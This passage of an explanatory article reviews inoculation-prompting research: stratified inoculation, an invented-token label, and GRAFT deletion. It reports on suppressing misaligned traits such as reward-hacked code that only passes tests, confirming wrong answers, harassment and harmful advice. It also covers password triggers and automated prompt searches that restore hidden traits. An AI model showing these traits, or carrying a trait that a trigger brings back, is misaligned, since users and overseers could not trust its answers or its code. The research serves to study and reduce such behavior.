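These results help explain why inoculation has worked better at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. But they tested the models without the training instruction, so the figures don't show how much of the trait the instruction could bring back. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has since used inoculation in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

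### Labeling only the mixed examples

Inoculation normally puts the instruction in front of every example, including clean ones. The model then never sees the desired behavior without the instruction, and may associate that behavior with the instruction too. Stratified inoculation, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced in September 2026, puts the instruction only in front of examples that might contain the bad trait. The clean examples appear under various ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the trait, and the model sees each clean example several times.

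In the main experiments, 5% of the data was clean, and repeating it raised its share of training to 25%. In a run of 10,000 examples, for instance, 500 clean ones would appear five times each, alongside 7,500 mixed ones. The researchers tested six combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

They also compared labeling with two versions of filtering. The first trained only on the clean 5%, which is all a developer would have left after deleting every mixed example. The resulting models learned much less of the desired behavior than models trained with stratified inoculation. The second repeated this small dataset to match the full amount of training, which helped but badly damaged the quality of the answers.

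The other version used a full-sized set of clean examples, which a developer in this position wouldn't have. Stratified inoculation nearly matched that version on the desired behavior and suppressed the bad trait about as well under a standard prompt. Over a wider range of ordinary prompts, it suppressed the bad trait less well than that version did, but better than ordinary inoculation.

Mistakenly putting mixed examples among the clean ones made the bad trait appear much more often, but labeling clean examples as mixed did little harm. A developer can therefore set a strict standard for what counts as clean. Repeating the clean examples reduced the bad trait even when they made up only 1% of the data.

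The training instruction could still bring the trait back. Replacing some of the answers under the instruction with clean ones reduced this effect roughly in proportion, so replacing half cut the trait by about half. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied the trait to a password that a company could delete from users' messages. The wrong passwords they tried brought out the trait much less than the right one did.

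### A label that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes's method, published in November 2026, replaces the English instruction with an invented token. They first teach the model what the token means by training only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. They then fine-tune the model with the token in front of the mixed examples, and delete the token before deployment. Users can't enter it because the tokenizer can no longer produce it.

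They tested the method on three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. A Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice with an English label gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when someone typed the label, compared with 0.1% for the invented token. Across the main tasks, the rate was 12% to 32% with English labels and at most 8% with the token, excluding cases where the test didn't distinguish the methods. The token suppressed the trait in normal use about as well as an English label.

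However, the trait was still in the model. Attackers who had the weights could bring it back by searching automatically for effective prompts. They restored it almost as much in Gemma as with an English label, and about half as much in OLMo, but the search didn't work on Qwen. The token also weakened the wanted trait in OLMo, where historical background appeared in 15% to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% for the English label.

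### Hiding a trait or deleting it

Africa and Holmes also tested GRAFT, which deletes the trait. Like gradient masking in pretraining, it directs what the model learns from flagged examples into separate parameters, which the developer then removes. The table shows how often OLMo displayed three other traits when prompts asked for them. The harassment figure is a score from 0 to 100.

| Trait | No protection | English label | Invented token | GRAFT |
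|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that only passes the tests | 93.6% | 80.9% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Confirming a wrong answer | 22.5% | 32.9% | 26.7% | 19.7% |
| Harassment | 81.8 | 26.4 | 40.6 | 4.8 |

The token did nearly as well as deletion on the coding task and kept more of the model's ability. The model wrote correct code in 55.6% of cases with the token, compared with 49.9% with deletion. The token failed on the other two traits. GRAFT had the lowest rate for all three traits, but it kept less of the desired behavior in several tests, and some runs on the other models produced incoherent answers.

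Filtering is better for fine-tuning when enough clean examples remain to teach the skill. If the developer also checks the reasoning and the source of model-written examples, the model has no bad examples from which to learn a trait that a prompt could later bring back. Labeling is better when almost every useful example also contains the bad trait. Stratified inoculation then makes better use of the few clean examples than training on them alone.

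As with labels in pretraining, hiding a trait behind a label is acceptable only if the trait is mild or the company can block the label. Labeling is a poor way to handle hazardous knowledge. Tan and colleagues distinguish inoculation from unlearning because the model may still learn the knowledge, so a developer fine-tuning on biology papers should remove the dangerous ones, even if few papers remain.
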